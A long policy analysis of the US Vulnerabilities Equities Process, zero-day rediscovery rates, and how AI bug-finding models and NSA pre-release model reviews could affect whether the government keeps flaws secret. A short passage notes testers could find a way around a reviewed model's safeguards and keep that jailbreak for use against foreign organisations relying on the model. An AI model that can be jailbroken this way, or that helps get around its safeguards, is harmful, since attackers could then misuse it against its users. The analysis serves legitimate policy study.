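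WannaCry is stronger evidence about the risk of theft than about the harm of secrecy. Officials who keep a flaw secret assume that they can also keep the exploit secure, and in this case the NSA couldn't. The argument against secrecy itself is less simple than people often suggest, because Microsoft had released a patch in March, probably after a warning from the NSA, so the flaw was no longer a zero-day when the attack came in May. The victims hadn't installed the update, or were running versions of Windows too old to receive it. Earlier disclosure would have given them more time, though some would still have been exposed.

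The Trump administration published the current rules in November 2017. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) describes the release as a response to growing demands for openness after the Shadow Brokers leak. Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator and previously head of the NSA's hacking unit, argued that the government needed to keep some flaws secret for use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked", according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017). That is a fair argument for keeping a few, since there may be no other technical way to reach a foreign spy service that installs every update.

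### Which flaws qualify

The U.S. rules are in the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), usually called the VEP charter. It gives priority to disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security. It applies across the government, including to contractors, and covers commercial products, open-source software and industrial control systems.

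A flaw enters the process if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. The charter counts a flaw as publicly known once the product's maker is aware of it, even if no one else knows and no patch exists, so an agency that learns of such a flaw does not have to submit it. This gap is odd, because an unpatched flaw is just as useful to an intruder the day after the maker hears about it. The gap mattered less when makers received few reports and could fix the flaws promptly.

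The charter applies when the government "obtains knowledge" of a flaw, even if someone else found it. The original 2010 policy, which the U.S. government (2015) released after a lawsuit, refers to flaws that private companies or foreign allies had disclosed to the government before the flaws entered the process.

### A router flaw, step by step

Suppose millions of American homes and small clinics use a cheap router called the Linden, and a foreign defence ministry uses the same model in its branch offices. An NSA analyst discovers that a malformed message from the internet gives the sender full control of a Linden without a password. The maker doesn't know about the flaw. If the analyst had only noticed that owners never change the factory password, there would be nothing to review, because the charter doesn't treat poor configuration as a vulnerability.

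The NSA has to submit the flaw "as soon as practicable", which is the loosest deadline in the process. The agency describes the flaw, lists the affected products and recommends either telling the maker or restricting the information, the charter's term for keeping it secret. The submission goes to an executive secretariat, which is also at the NSA. In this case, the agency recommends restriction and files the submission on a Monday.

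By Tuesday the secretariat must notify the other members of the Equities Review Board. Ten departments and agencies have seats:

- the Office of Management and Budget
- the Office of the Director of National Intelligence
- the Treasury
- the State Department
- the Justice Department, including the FBI
- Homeland Security
- the Energy Department
- the Defense Department, including the NSA and Cyber Command
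- the Commerce Department
- the CIA

The other agencies have five business days, until the following Tuesday, to claim an interest in the Linden and say whether they agree with the NSA. The CIA agrees, but Homeland Security, which has to worry about the clinics, does not.

The NSA, Homeland Security and the secretariat then have seven business days, until the Thursday of the third week, to reach an agreement. If they fail, they present options to the full board. The board meets monthly, or sooner if a case is urgent, so a dispute like this one could take about seven weeks to reach it. Members try to reach consensus and vote if they can't. A member that loses the vote can contest the result, which moves the dispute into the National Security Council's usual process for resolving disagreements between departments. Homeland Security could in principle take the Linden case to the president, though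 a department probably wouldn't risk that much goodwill over a router.

If the board decides on disclosure, the NSA should tell the maker within seven business days. The board can't order the maker to write a patch or the clinics to install it. If the board decides on restriction, the NSA can use the flaw against the ministry, and the board reviews the case every year until it decides to disclose the flaw, the flaw becomes public, or the flaw no longer exists.

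An emergency rule covers the time between annual reviews. If the government learns that criminals or a foreign service are exploiting the Linden flaw, the agencies must tell the secretariat, and members have one business day to decide whether to disclose the flaw. The rule protects the clinics only if somebody notices the attack. Few people monitor their routers, and a competent foreign service would try to leave no trace, so attackers could exploit the flaw for years without triggering the rule.

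The board also has options short of full disclosure or full secrecy. It could advise the clinics to switch off the Linden's remote management feature without telling them why, or warn allied governments through classified channels. It could let the NSA use the flaw only against the ministry. It could also inform the maker by "indirect means", a phrase the charter uses but doesn't explain. Partial measures like these are risky too, because an attentive hacker who sees unusual advice about one router will know where to look.

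### What the board weighs

An annex to the charter lists four groups of questions that the members should consider. The defensive questions are about how widely people use the product, how much they rely on it, what an attacker would need in order to exploit the flaw, how much harm could follow, and how likely others are to find the flaw. For the Linden, nearly all the answers are reasons to disclose the flaw. An attacker needs only an internet connection, and there are millions of targets.

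The second group concerns the flaw's value for spying, military operations and police work. Members ask whether it works against high-priority targets, whether the government could get the same results another way, and whether disclosure would expose a source or method. If the NSA already has an informant in a target ministry, for example, the case for keeping the flaw secret is much weaker. The last two groups concern how the government's relations with industry and with other countries would change if people found out that it had known about the flaw.

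Some of the defensive questions can count against disclosure. Members should consider whether enough users would install a patch to outweigh what attackers would learn from it. Owners rarely update cheap routers, so the NSA could argue that disclosing the Linden flaw would help criminals while leaving most clinics exposed, and it might be right in the short run. But the same argument would justify keeping almost any flaw secret in the worst-maintained products.

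The charter gives no weights or formula for combining the answers. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist who now runs Luta Security, doubts that the government can estimate the risk reliably. She told Zero Day that even Microsoft finds this hard, because resellers and other companies build its code into medical devices, banking machines and infrastructure without Microsoft's knowledge. The Linden's maker might likewise have sold its software to five other brands.

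Nobody outside the government takes part in the decision, which was one of the main complaints from civil liberties groups when the original rules came out. The Linden's maker would know about the other brands, but can't be consulted because asking would give the secret away. A former judge or engineer with a clearance could speak for the public without exposing the secret, but the charter doesn't provide a seat for one.

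### The exceptions

Some flaws are excluded from the board's review. Under paragraph 5.4 of the charter, decisions may be "subject to restrictions by partner agreements and sensitive operations". The agency that holds an excluded flaw records it internally and reports it to the board's chair. The other members learn only how many flaws each agency has excluded. A classified annex details the excluded categories.

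According to Zetter, the two main forms of partner agreement are nondisclosure agreements, under which an agency buys a flaw from a private seller, and memoranda of understanding, under which a foreign government shares one. Both exemptions are legitimate, because sellers and allies would stop sharing their secrets if these went to ten departments and then to the software's maker. The NSA would then lose the flaw, and the public would still not get a patch.

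The exemption for purchases is still hard to defend. Zetter points out that a seller would want a nondisclosure agreement when the sale isn't exclusive and the seller hopes to find more customers. If the NSA bought the Linden flaw on those terms, it would know that the seller was offering other buyers the same way into American clinics. That is among the strongest reasons to disclose a flaw, yet the agreement can exempt the flaw from review. An agency could also sign such agreements partly to avoid the board's review, and outsiders would have no way to tell.

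The term "sensitive operations" is even vaguer. It could cover only a handful of flaws whose discussion would endanger a particular mission, or most of the flaws the NSA's hackers use. Only people who have read the annex know which. Another exemption benefits the public by letting flaws found through security research or incident response skip the wait for the board if the agency intends to disclose them quickly.

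### What happened to the flaws

Officials have said for years that the government discloses more than 90% of the flaws that go through review, and the NSA has used the figure to answer accusations of hoarding. The figure may well be accurate, but it counts every flaw equally. Suppose the board reviews 100 flaws, of which eight are as powerful as the Linden's and 92 affect obscure products or need physical access to the machine. The board could keep the eight, disclose the 92 that are of little use to the NSA, and report a disclosure rate of 92%.

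The percentage also leaves out the flaws excluded under paragraph 5.4, which probably include some of the most valuable, since agencies pay for flaws they intend to use. It doesn't show how long agencies held flaws before disclosing them, either. An agency can exploit a flaw for years and disclose it when it is no longer needed.

Congress tried to get better numbers with a 2019 law that requires the Director of National Intelligence to tell the intelligence committees each year how many flaws went to review, how many the government disclosed, and how many it excluded, by category. Those figures are classified, but an unclassified appendix must give the number disclosed and the number of those known to have been patched. A 2022 amendment requires the director to publish that appendix.

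Senator Ron Wyden released the first appendix in early 2025. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* is three short paragraphs long. The government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in the 2023 fiscal year, of which 29 were new submissions and ten were flaws from earlier years that the board had reconsidered.

Those ten show that the annual review sometimes changes a decision, and that disclosure figures include flaws the government has already kept for at least a year. The appendix doesn't give reasons for the changes. The board may have learned that someone else was using the flaws, or the agencies may have found better ones.

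If the board disclosed 90% of new submissions in 2023, the 29 disclosures imply about 32 submissions, of which it kept only three. That would fit Healey's picture of a small collection. But at that rate, that year's ten reversals would equal more than three years' worth of kept flaws. The board may have been releasing flaws it had accumulated over many years, or it may normally keep more than 10% of submissions. Outsiders cannot tell without knowing the number of submissions.

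The law also calls for the number of disclosed flaws that were patched, but the appendix lists it as "unknown" because the intelligence agencies don't collect it. The government therefore can't show that its disclosures made anyone safer. If the Linden's maker had gone out of business and never issued a fix, the case would still count among the 39. The appendices for earlier years were missing when Zetter wrote, although the publication duty dates back to 2018. No later appendix seems to have appeared since.

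An aide to Wyden told Zetter that the public still doesn't know how many decisions are unanimous, how often the agencies that hack outvote those that defend, or how many cases are appealed. Before the charter came out, Dave Aitel, a former NSA security scientist, and Matt Tait, formerly of Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ, were harsher, writing that the process "provides thin public relations cover", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *NSA will continue to disclose zero-day bugs under Trump... for now*. Publishing the rules has answered part of that complaint. The ten reversals suggest that the board has some effect, but the figures are too limited to rule out that the important decisions are made elsewhere.

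### Is the process still in force?

The 2017 charter for the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) is probably still in effect. The reporting law, which refers to that charter "or any successor document", was still in force in April 2026, and no revised charter appears to have become public in 2025 or 2026. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, September 2026) treats the VEP as the current American process and argues that a coming flood of AI-discovered flaws requires changes to it.

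Officials may nonetheless have changed how they apply the rules. In May 2025 Alexei Bulazel, the National Security Council's senior director for cyber, wanted to make offensive hacking a normal tool of American power, according to Defense One's *Top NSC official wants to normalize offensive hacking* (2025). The council oversees the VEP, so its attitude matters. Healey told Zetter early that year that he could easily imagine the default switching from disclosure to secrecy. An administration could make that switch without changing the charter, by finding an "overriding interest" more often.

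People had similar fears at the start of Trump's first term. Rob Knake, a former cybersecurity director at the National Security Council, described the new team's early thinking in 2017 as "very offense-oriented". But later that year the administration published a charter that favours disclosing vulnerabilities, so tough talk about hacking is weak evidence that the rules will change. However, the first administration was also dealing with the embarrassment of WannaCry, and the second has had no comparable reason to reassure the public.

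Almost everything in the charter is policy that a president can rewrite, possibly in a classified document, and Congress might not find out promptly. The law requires an intelligence agency to tell the intelligence committees within 30 days if it significantly changes how it decides which flaws to submit. That would cover a decision by the NSA to send the board fewer flaws, but it doesn't clearly cover a change in how the board votes. The requirement also doesn't apply to Cyber Command, which isn't an intelligence agency.

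## Does AI make secret vulnerabilities worth more or less?

An agency that keeps a flaw secret risks someone else finding it. The Equities Review Board is supposed to weigh this risk of rediscovery, but it had very little data until 2017, when two studies tried to measure the risk.

### RAND's 207 exploits

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, examined 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. RAND had rare access to these exploits, which came from a private research group code-named BUSBY. Some of the group's staff had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products. Three analysts searched public databases, mailing lists and blogs for each flaw, and counted it as dead once someone outside the group had made it public.

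Outsiders had exposed about 40% of the flaws over the whole period, and about 5.7% of the stock in a typical year. The flaws lasted an average of 6.9 years from discovery, but a quarter lasted no more than 18 months and another quarter lasted over nine and a half years. The type of flaw, the platform and whether the code was open made no clear difference to how long a flaw lasted, though the sample may have been too small to show one. A review board therefore had no reliable way to tell which flaws would last.

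The study's main weakness is that it counts only public discoveries. A foreign intelligence service that found one of BUSBY's flaws would have kept quiet, so the study would still have counted the flaw as secret. Ablon and Bogart used public finders as a stand-in for hostile ones and called this a weak assumption.

The study's two best-known results, a rate of 5.7% a year and an average life of 6.9 years, are also hard to reconcile. If flaws lost their secrecy at a steady 5.7% a year, half would still be secret after almost 12 years, but the study's survival curve reaches that point at about five. An average life of 6.9 years implies a rate nearer 13.5%. Part of the gap probably arises because 5.7% is a median across years, so a few years with very high rates barely affect it. People who quote only the 5.7% make secrecy look safer than the rest of the study does.

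### The higher estimates

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used public reports of serious flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, rather than a private stock of vulnerabilities. It counted a flaw as rediscovered when two different parties reported it. The rediscovery rate was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. OpenSSL had only two rediscoveries among 57 flaws. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

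These figures are corrected from a first version that gave 15% to 20% a year, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. Herr and Schneier (2017) later admitted in *What You See Is What You Get* that many of the Chrome duplicates came from Google's own automated testing or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. They also withdrew a claim about the NSA's collection, because outsiders don't know which flaws an intelligence agency would want.

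Even the corrected rates aren't quite yearly, because the count for each flaw stops when the flaw becomes public, which may be only weeks after the first report. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) points out that a flaw that takes longer to patch gives others more time to find it. A flaw that an agency keeps secret for a full year could therefore have a higher rediscovery rate. On the other hand, bug hunters seek rewards in the same popular products, so they probably find the same flaws as one another more often than government hackers do.

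A Shadow Brokers leak provides one small piece of evidence about the NSA itself. Of five serious flaws in the leak, one had already been used in other people's attacks and had a patch. Herr and colleagues warn against reading much into that 20%, since nobody knows how typical the leaked flaws were.

### How quickly a secret decays

If the chance that someone else finds a flaw in any one year is *r*, the chance that it is still secret after *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*. If *r* is 5.7%, the chance that the flaw in the imaginary Linden router stays secret for three years is 0.943 × 0.943 × 0.943, or about 84%.

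| Yearly rediscovery rate | Still secret after one year | Still secret after three years | Time until half are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7%, from Ablon and Bogart | 94% | 84% | 11.8 years |
| 20%, close to the Android figure | 80% | 51% | 3.1 years |
| 60%, an illustration | 40% | 6% | 9 months |

Programmers can also remove a secret flaw without noticing it. Exploit developers told the RAND researchers that most of their exploits stopped working because programmers had rewritten the code for other reasons.

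### Why similar models break the formula

The formula assumes that each year brings the same independent chance of someone else finding the flaw. It also ignores how the agency found the flaw, which matters a great deal once many people use the same models. Few others may be able to repeat an NSA analyst's discovery of the Linden flaw if it took years of unusual expertise, but if the analyst found it by asking Mythos, anyone else with Mythos can ask the same question.

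If a rival repeated the thousand-run search that found the old OpenBSD flaw, and each run had a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the rival would have a 63% chance of finding the same flaw. A yearly rediscovery rate of 60% is therefore plausible for a flaw that a widely available model can find, even if only one serious rival is looking.

Both 2017 studies anticipated this. Ablon and Bogart noted that even a deeply buried flaw could have several finders if researchers all used the same techniques. Herr and colleagues argued that attackers are more likely to get hold of a widely available tool. They also pointed out that two separate teams found Heartbleed within days of each other, after it had been in OpenSSL for years.

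If a model can't recognise a certain kind of flaw, everyone who relies on that model will miss it, which can keep the flaw secret for a while. When a better model comes out, many people may find the flaw in the same week. An agency with ten similar flaws could lose them all at once, so a year without losses is weak evidence that the next year will be the same.

### What the 2026 evidence shows

Nobody seems to have published a rediscovery rate for AI models. Anthropic gave no figure when it shortened its disclosure deadlines, and the duplicates in its ledger don't measure overlap with other people's models. Niels Provos's replication of Mythos findings is weak evidence about rediscovery, because repeating a known result is easier than finding it independently.

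AISLE's system found flaws in curl that Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools had missed, which is some evidence that different models' findings don't overlap heavily. But curl is so well audited that the easy flaws, which every model would find, were probably already gone. A proper test would give several models the same programs and budget, then count the shared findings. The British and American testing institutes already have access to the models needed.

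### Why a secret may be worth less

Software makers now search their own products for bugs on a scale that threatens any secret stock of vulnerabilities. In April 2026 alone, Mythos found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software, according to a ProPublica investigation that Techdirt republished. Any government holding a secret SharePoint vulnerability that spring risked losing it in the next update.

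How much such searches reduce the supply of flaws depends on how many exist, and experts disagreed about that long before Mythos. Ablon and Bogart contrast Schneier, who thought flaws were plentiful, with the security specialist Dan Geer, who thought them sparse enough for the US government to corner the market. If Schneier is right, spies would still have plenty of flaws to exploit even if Microsoft fixed all 231 bugs. Nearly all recent reports to curl were of low severity, which suggests that serious flaws run out first in well-maintained software.

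*AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the cryptographer Matthew Green has applied the same reasoning to police hacking. Governments buy hacking tools when encryption keeps them out of a suspect's phone. If technology companies use AI to find and patch flaws continuously, those tools stop working even though the encryption is no stronger. This seems especially likely for phones, because their makers can send fixes directly to users.

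### Why a short lead may be worth more

Many other products will stay vulnerable for much longer. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, writes that organisations take 243 days on average to patch a flaw. Attackers now start exploiting one about three hours after disclosure, down from ten months five years ago. A spy agency could therefore keep using a flaw against ordinary targets for months after it became public. Healey expects AI defences to help mainly the best-funded organisations and the customers of big platforms. Home routers like the Linden, medical devices and industrial equipment will mostly not benefit.

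AI also makes short-lived flaws more useful, because it shortens the time needed to write an exploit. BUSBY's developers took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, so they could have used a flaw that stayed secret for a month for only about a week. Healey cites an Anthropic test in which Mythos produced eight exploits from known flaws within hours, for well under $20,000. A week's access can be enough for a spy, who needs the flaw to get in and can then stay hidden inside.

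An agency that can easily find another way into a target loses little by reporting the flaw it has, so it should find it harder to claim an "overriding interest" in keeping that flaw secret. This argument doesn't hold for the rare target with only one known way in.

The biggest advantage would come from having a stronger model than anyone else. Suppose the NSA finds a flaw with a model that its rivals will match in six months, roughly the lag the British institute measured for one Chinese open model. If the chance of someone else finding the flaw is 5.7% a year until then and 60% a year afterwards, the flaw has a 97% chance of staying secret for six months, 61% for a year and 10% for three years. Those odds favour finding a flaw first and using it at once over storing it for years.

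### Can the review board keep up?

Healey and Daniel, who have both worked on cybersecurity at the White House, argue that the United States must change how it decides which flaws to keep for offensive operations, because a flood of them is coming. Their title refers to "moving beyond" the present process. They point out that NSA hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to tell the makers of the affected products.

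The arithmetic supports them, given that the board normally meets only once a month. Suppose the NSA found 231 flaws in one product in a month, as Mythos did in SharePoint, and wanted to keep a tenth of them secret over another department's objection. At an hour each, the 23 disputes would take about three working days. Ten such products would take 230 hours, which is more than a working month.

Most flaws wouldn't need a hearing because agencies would agree to disclose them. Flaws that a software maker finds in its own code never enter the process. The volume becomes unmanageable only if the government searches on a large scale and wants to keep a good share of what it finds. Even at low volume, a yearly recheck of kept flaws is too infrequent. If 60% of flaws are rediscovered within a year, someone else would find most of the kept ones before their first recheck.

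General rules could replace some of the meetings. For example, the government could automatically disclose any flaw that a publicly available model can find. An agency could test this privately by running an open-weight model on its own computers. Board members now have to guess whether others could find a flaw, and the test would give them some evidence. But a thousand-run test would probably miss a flaw that turns up once in 10,000 runs, and a rival with ten times the budget would more likely than not find it. General rules could also favour secrecy, such as by giving the NSA standing permission to keep every router flaw.

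### The reply from those who use exploits

Intelligence officials say they need some secret flaws whatever the general odds of rediscovery, as the White House argued when it published the charter. Even Herr and Schneier (2017), who produced the higher estimates of those odds, wrote in *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* that a modern intelligence organisation must keep access to some flaws.

Ablon and Bogart reason that if two rival states hold different flaws, the one that discloses its own loses the use of them while the other keeps all of its flaws. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* concluded that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws live long enough, even a board acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose. The same reasoning favours disclosure when rediscovery is common. Herr told CyberScoop in 2017 that high rediscovery rates meant the government should keep fewer flaws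 or examine them more aggressively.

All of these arguments predate AI models that can find thousands of flaws. If rival states search with similar models, their stocks of secret vulnerabilities will overlap more, which weakens the case for keeping a large stock. The case for keeping a small one may get stronger once software makers have closed the easier ways into their products.

Police are in a harder position because they often need to open one particular phone and can't wait for a better opportunity. In 2016 the FBI reportedly spent about $1 million on a technique to unlock a single iPhone. If fewer exploits reach the market, prices will probably rise beyond what most police forces can pay. Some forces may then again ask lawmakers for built-in access to encrypted phones, which would put a deliberate weakness in everyone's phone.

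## Could the reviewing agency keep or use what the models find?

The NSA is better placed than the police to find exploits. If developers volunteer their models, the agency can have access for up to a month while its rivals still lack them. A newly found flaw is most likely to stay secret during that time. The 2017 charter of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) governs whether the NSA may keep such a flaw secret, but the charter predates model reviews. Executive Order 14409 created the reviews but doesn't mention the VEP or flaws found in testing. How the VEP applies to a flaw found in a review depends on how the flaw reaches the agency.

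### Flaws that turn up during a test

A model may have memorized published flaws, so a good tester will also have Heron, the hypothetical model, search real software for new ones. If Heron does well, the tester will have zero-days. Suppose that in the third week of testing at the NSA, Heron finds a way into the Linden, the imaginary router used by both American clinics and a foreign ministry.

The charter should apply, because it covers any new flaw of which the U.S. government "obtains knowledge". The NSA would have to submit a flaw found during a review even though it was only grading the model. But it isn't clear when an agency "knows" about a flaw a model has found. A week of searching could leave hundreds of unread reports on the NSA's servers, much like Anthropic's own backlog. The NSA could argue that it doesn't know of a flaw until a specialist confirms it, then go back to the unread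 reports months later when it needs one for a mission.

The charter's exception for "partner agreements" might also keep the flaw from the review board. Agencies mainly use it for flaws they buy or allies share. But a contract for access to Heron is also an agreement with an outside party, and the order calls for nondisclosure terms. Those terms should protect the developer's secrets, but if they covered everything Heron produces, the NSA could say it wasn't free to tell the Linden's maker about the flaw. The charter's list of excepted categories is classified, so outsiders can't tell whether access contracts count.

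The order doesn't cover what happens to findings when the access period ends. Its "use" requirement could stop the NSA from running Heron for spying, but the agency would still know about the router flaw after giving the model back. The Linden's maker isn't a party to the contract and probably couldn't enforce it.

Testers may also find weaknesses in Heron itself, such as a way around its safeguards. The charter's phrase "information systems and technologies" is broad enough to include an AI model, though it was probably not written with jailbreaks in mind. Under the order, agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". The NSA could perhaps keep an effective jailbreak for use against a foreign organisation that later relied on Heron.

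Heron might find a flaw that the NSA already holds. That would be strong evidence that the flaw won't stay secret for long after the model's release. But the charter's emergency rule applies only when someone is exploiting a flaw, so the agency could wait for the next annual recheck.

### Flaws that companies report

The charter is weaker when someone else reports the flaw, because it counts a flaw as publicly known once the product's maker is aware of it. If Anthropic tells the government first, the VEP applies. But if Anthropic emails the Linden's maker on Monday and a government office on Tuesday, the NSA never has to submit the flaw, and the charter doesn't stop the agency's hackers from using it before the clinics install a patch.

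Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse, could receive reports of flaws either way. According to the order's text in the Federal Register, the clearinghouse also "discovers and validates" vulnerabilities, so its staff will sometimes know about a flaw before the maker does. The NSA's director helps set it up. The clearinghouse's stated job is to get software fixed, but the order has no rule on which agencies may read its list or whether they may exploit the flaws on it. The "use" and nondisclosure requirements cover access to models, not reports of flaws.

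A shared list could hold far more flaws than the NSA is likely to have found by itself. Healey estimated that the government's whole stock of zero-days numbered in the dozens. In May 2026, Anthropic alone had 827 confirmed serious flaws that it hadn't yet managed to report.

Someone at the clearinghouse also has to decide which flaws to send out first. Putting the Linden flaw at the bottom of a list of thousands would leave it open for months without any formal decision to keep it, and outsiders would see only an ordinary backlog. Confidentiality promises to the companies that send in flaws could reduce or increase this risk. A promise to use their reports only for repairs would restrain the NSA, but a promise not to pass the reports on might count as a partner agreement and keep them from the board.

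### Searching with the early-access model

The order calls the organisations that get a model after the government "other trusted partners", which suggests that the government is a trusted partner too. Such partners get models to look for flaws, but the order doesn't restrict the government to testing during its month with the model. Any such restriction would have to come from the "use" requirements, whose details are in the secret framework or in private contracts.

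If NSA staff spent March using Heron to look for flaws, the VEP would apply to what they found, as it does to flaws an analyst finds. The exception for "sensitive operations" could exempt some of those flaws, particularly if staff were looking for a way into a specific foreign network. A disputed case can take about seven weeks to reach the board, and by then Heron's partners would have been searching for weeks.

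The NSA already uses a frontier model to search software for flaws, though it got the model outside the review. It was one of 40 organisations with early access to Mythos, according to eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*. The agency reportedly scanned its own systems, then looked for flaws in Microsoft software and compared Mythos with its other tools. The model's speed impressed the agency. There seems to be no public record of whether the NSA told Microsoft about anything it found.

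In early June the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. The engineers were showing officials how to use the model and building custom applications, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026). *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) adds that two people familiar with the arrangement told the newspaper Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. It was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations or only set up the software. The arrangement relied on an explicit exception to the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic's products. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report.

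Semafor's short item *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* puts the claim more strongly than those details support, because helping an agency prepare for break-ins is different from carrying them out. In August the *New York Times* was still describing the NSA's use as experimental. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that parts of the agency lost access to the newer Mythos 5 when the export restrictions took effect, so the agency had that model by mid-June.

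### The order to adopt models quickly

On 5 June, three days after signing the order on reviews, Trump signed a memorandum on the government's own use of AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells defence and intelligence agencies to give their staff wide and prompt access to the leading models, and to change their purchasing procedures accordingly within 120 days.

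The memorandum also expands the NSA's work with the companies whose models it reviews. Its AI Security Center is to help willing developers protect their technology, for example through joint attack exercises and help with vetting staff. Its director helps write standard testing methods for national security AI. The agencies must also set up exchanges to share models with one another. The NSA could therefore be testing a company's model, helping to protect it and trying to acquire it at the same time.

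NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can switch off an AI system their missions depend on. Agencies must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. Access for a review, by contrast, needs to end after 30 days. The two rules don't strictly conflict, since missions shouldn't yet depend on a model under review. But a developer that wants a strict "use" clause for Heron might worry about annoying the officials who also buy its products.

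NSPM-11 has no published rule on vulnerabilities. Its civil liberties safeguards cover censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, and the privacy group EPIC dismisses them as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). A classified annex may contain more. It was due within 90 days, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

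In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz respond more favorably to the memorandum. Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, sees it as an attempt to combine speed with safeguards by having agencies test systems themselves and making their leaders answer for the results. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, likes the emphasis on human responsibility but questions whether anyone trusts this White House to put it into practice. Making agency leaders accountable is a poor check on whether agencies keep the flaws that models find, because the same leaders run the operations that would use those flaws.

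### Delaying a release

The NSA could also benefit from delaying a model's release, even if it never used the model. Suppose it holds 50 secret flaws, each with a 5.7% yearly chance of rediscovery while Heron is private and a 60% chance once Heron is public. In one month, it would expect to lose about four flaws to rediscovery if Heron were public, and probably none if Heron were still private. A delay would only postpone those losses, but an extra month can be long enough to break into a target.

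The VEP wouldn't cover advice to delay a model, because such advice isn't a decision about disclosing a flaw. Officials would have nothing to submit and would need no exception. The order's "use" and nondisclosure terms don't restrict such advice either, and the order doesn't require officials who ask for a delay to give reasons or declare an interest.

Officials could get some of the same benefit by leaving the Linden's maker off the list of trusted partners. Heron would come out on time, but the company best able to fix the router would start searching for flaws later. The known records of partner approvals came from the national cyber director's office, so the NSA may have little say in who is approved.

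VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and says it is "not entirely clear" why the administration keeps this heavier regulation quiet. The agency denies slowing AI. Even if it does slow some models, no public evidence shows that it does so to protect its own exploits. An official who fears what criminals would do with Heron might recommend the same delay.

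### The case against keeping the flaws

The best argument against letting the agency keep flaws secret comes from Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Guariglia (2026) testified to a House subcommittee on 4 June that different people often find the same vulnerability independently. This will happen more as AI makes searching easier, so it will become less valuable to keep a flaw secret and more valuable to fix it promptly. Guariglia wants the government to "fully commit" to disclosing flaws and helping to fix them.

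That argument applies to vulnerabilities in general, but it is especially strong for those found in a pre-release review, because Heron's other users may find the same ones in April or May that the NSA finds with it in March. If the agency kept them secret, it would leave clinics exposed, and the secret might last only weeks.

Guariglia's examples are weaker. They are EternalBlue and EpMe, an NSA exploit that Chinese hackers turned into their own tool, Jian. In both cases outsiders seem to have obtained the agency's exploit, so these are better examples of poor security than of independent discovery.

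Guariglia also warns that when agencies rely on private AI, company secrecy and government secrecy combine to keep out auditors and courts. This applies to model review, since the contract can hide the access terms and classification hides the test. Paganini makes a similar complaint about Mythos, asking why a spy agency can use it with no confirmed legal framework or congressional oversight if it is too risky for a security researcher to download.

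### The agency's best defence

The agency's defenders can point to officials' claim that the government discloses more than 90% of the flaws it reviews, although that figure doesn't show how important the undisclosed flaws are. Healey and Daniel also note that the NSA's hackers wanted to disclose some especially dangerous flaws. Rob Joyce, who once led the agency's hacking unit, didn't think the decision whether to disclose should be automatic. He called weighing the risks and benefits of vulnerabilities "a vital responsibility of the Federal Government", according to the National Cryptologic Foundation.

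The agency has to protect American systems that may contain the same flaws. Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified US systems during an exercise in which government testers played the attackers (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). It was unclear whether anyone could have exploited them immediately (iTnews, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US gov systems*). Still, an agency that keeps a flaw in widely used software secret puts networks it is supposed to defend at risk. It can shield classified networks without revealing the flaw, but it can't do the same for every clinic with a Linden.

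A person close to Anthropic told the *Financial Times* that good defence comes from building good attacks, and that adversaries will build attacking agents anyway. This is a reasonable argument for letting the NSA use Mythos, but it doesn't justify keeping the vulnerabilities Mythos finds secret, because an attack improves a defence only if someone then fixes the weakness.

The most persuasive defence is that the NSA can get these models without the review. It already had Mythos, and Defense One reported in August that federal customers could use GPT-5.6 about a month after its public release. The agency can also buy exploits from private sellers. If it abused a voluntary review, developers would have good reason to stop taking part.

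But early access could let the NSA search for vulnerabilities before most software makers had the same model, perhaps using a version without safeguards. An ordinary licence may not offer either advantage. Developers are also less free to withdraw than the word "voluntary" suggests, as Anthropic's experience in June showed.

### Opportunity and retention

There is good evidence that the NSA has the opportunity to keep such flaws. It can get early access to models, it is under orders to adopt them quickly, and it has reportedly used one to search Microsoft's software. There is also evidence that the government has kept flaws found by other means. EternalBlue used one, and in the 2023 fiscal year the government disclosed ten flaws that it had held back in earlier years.

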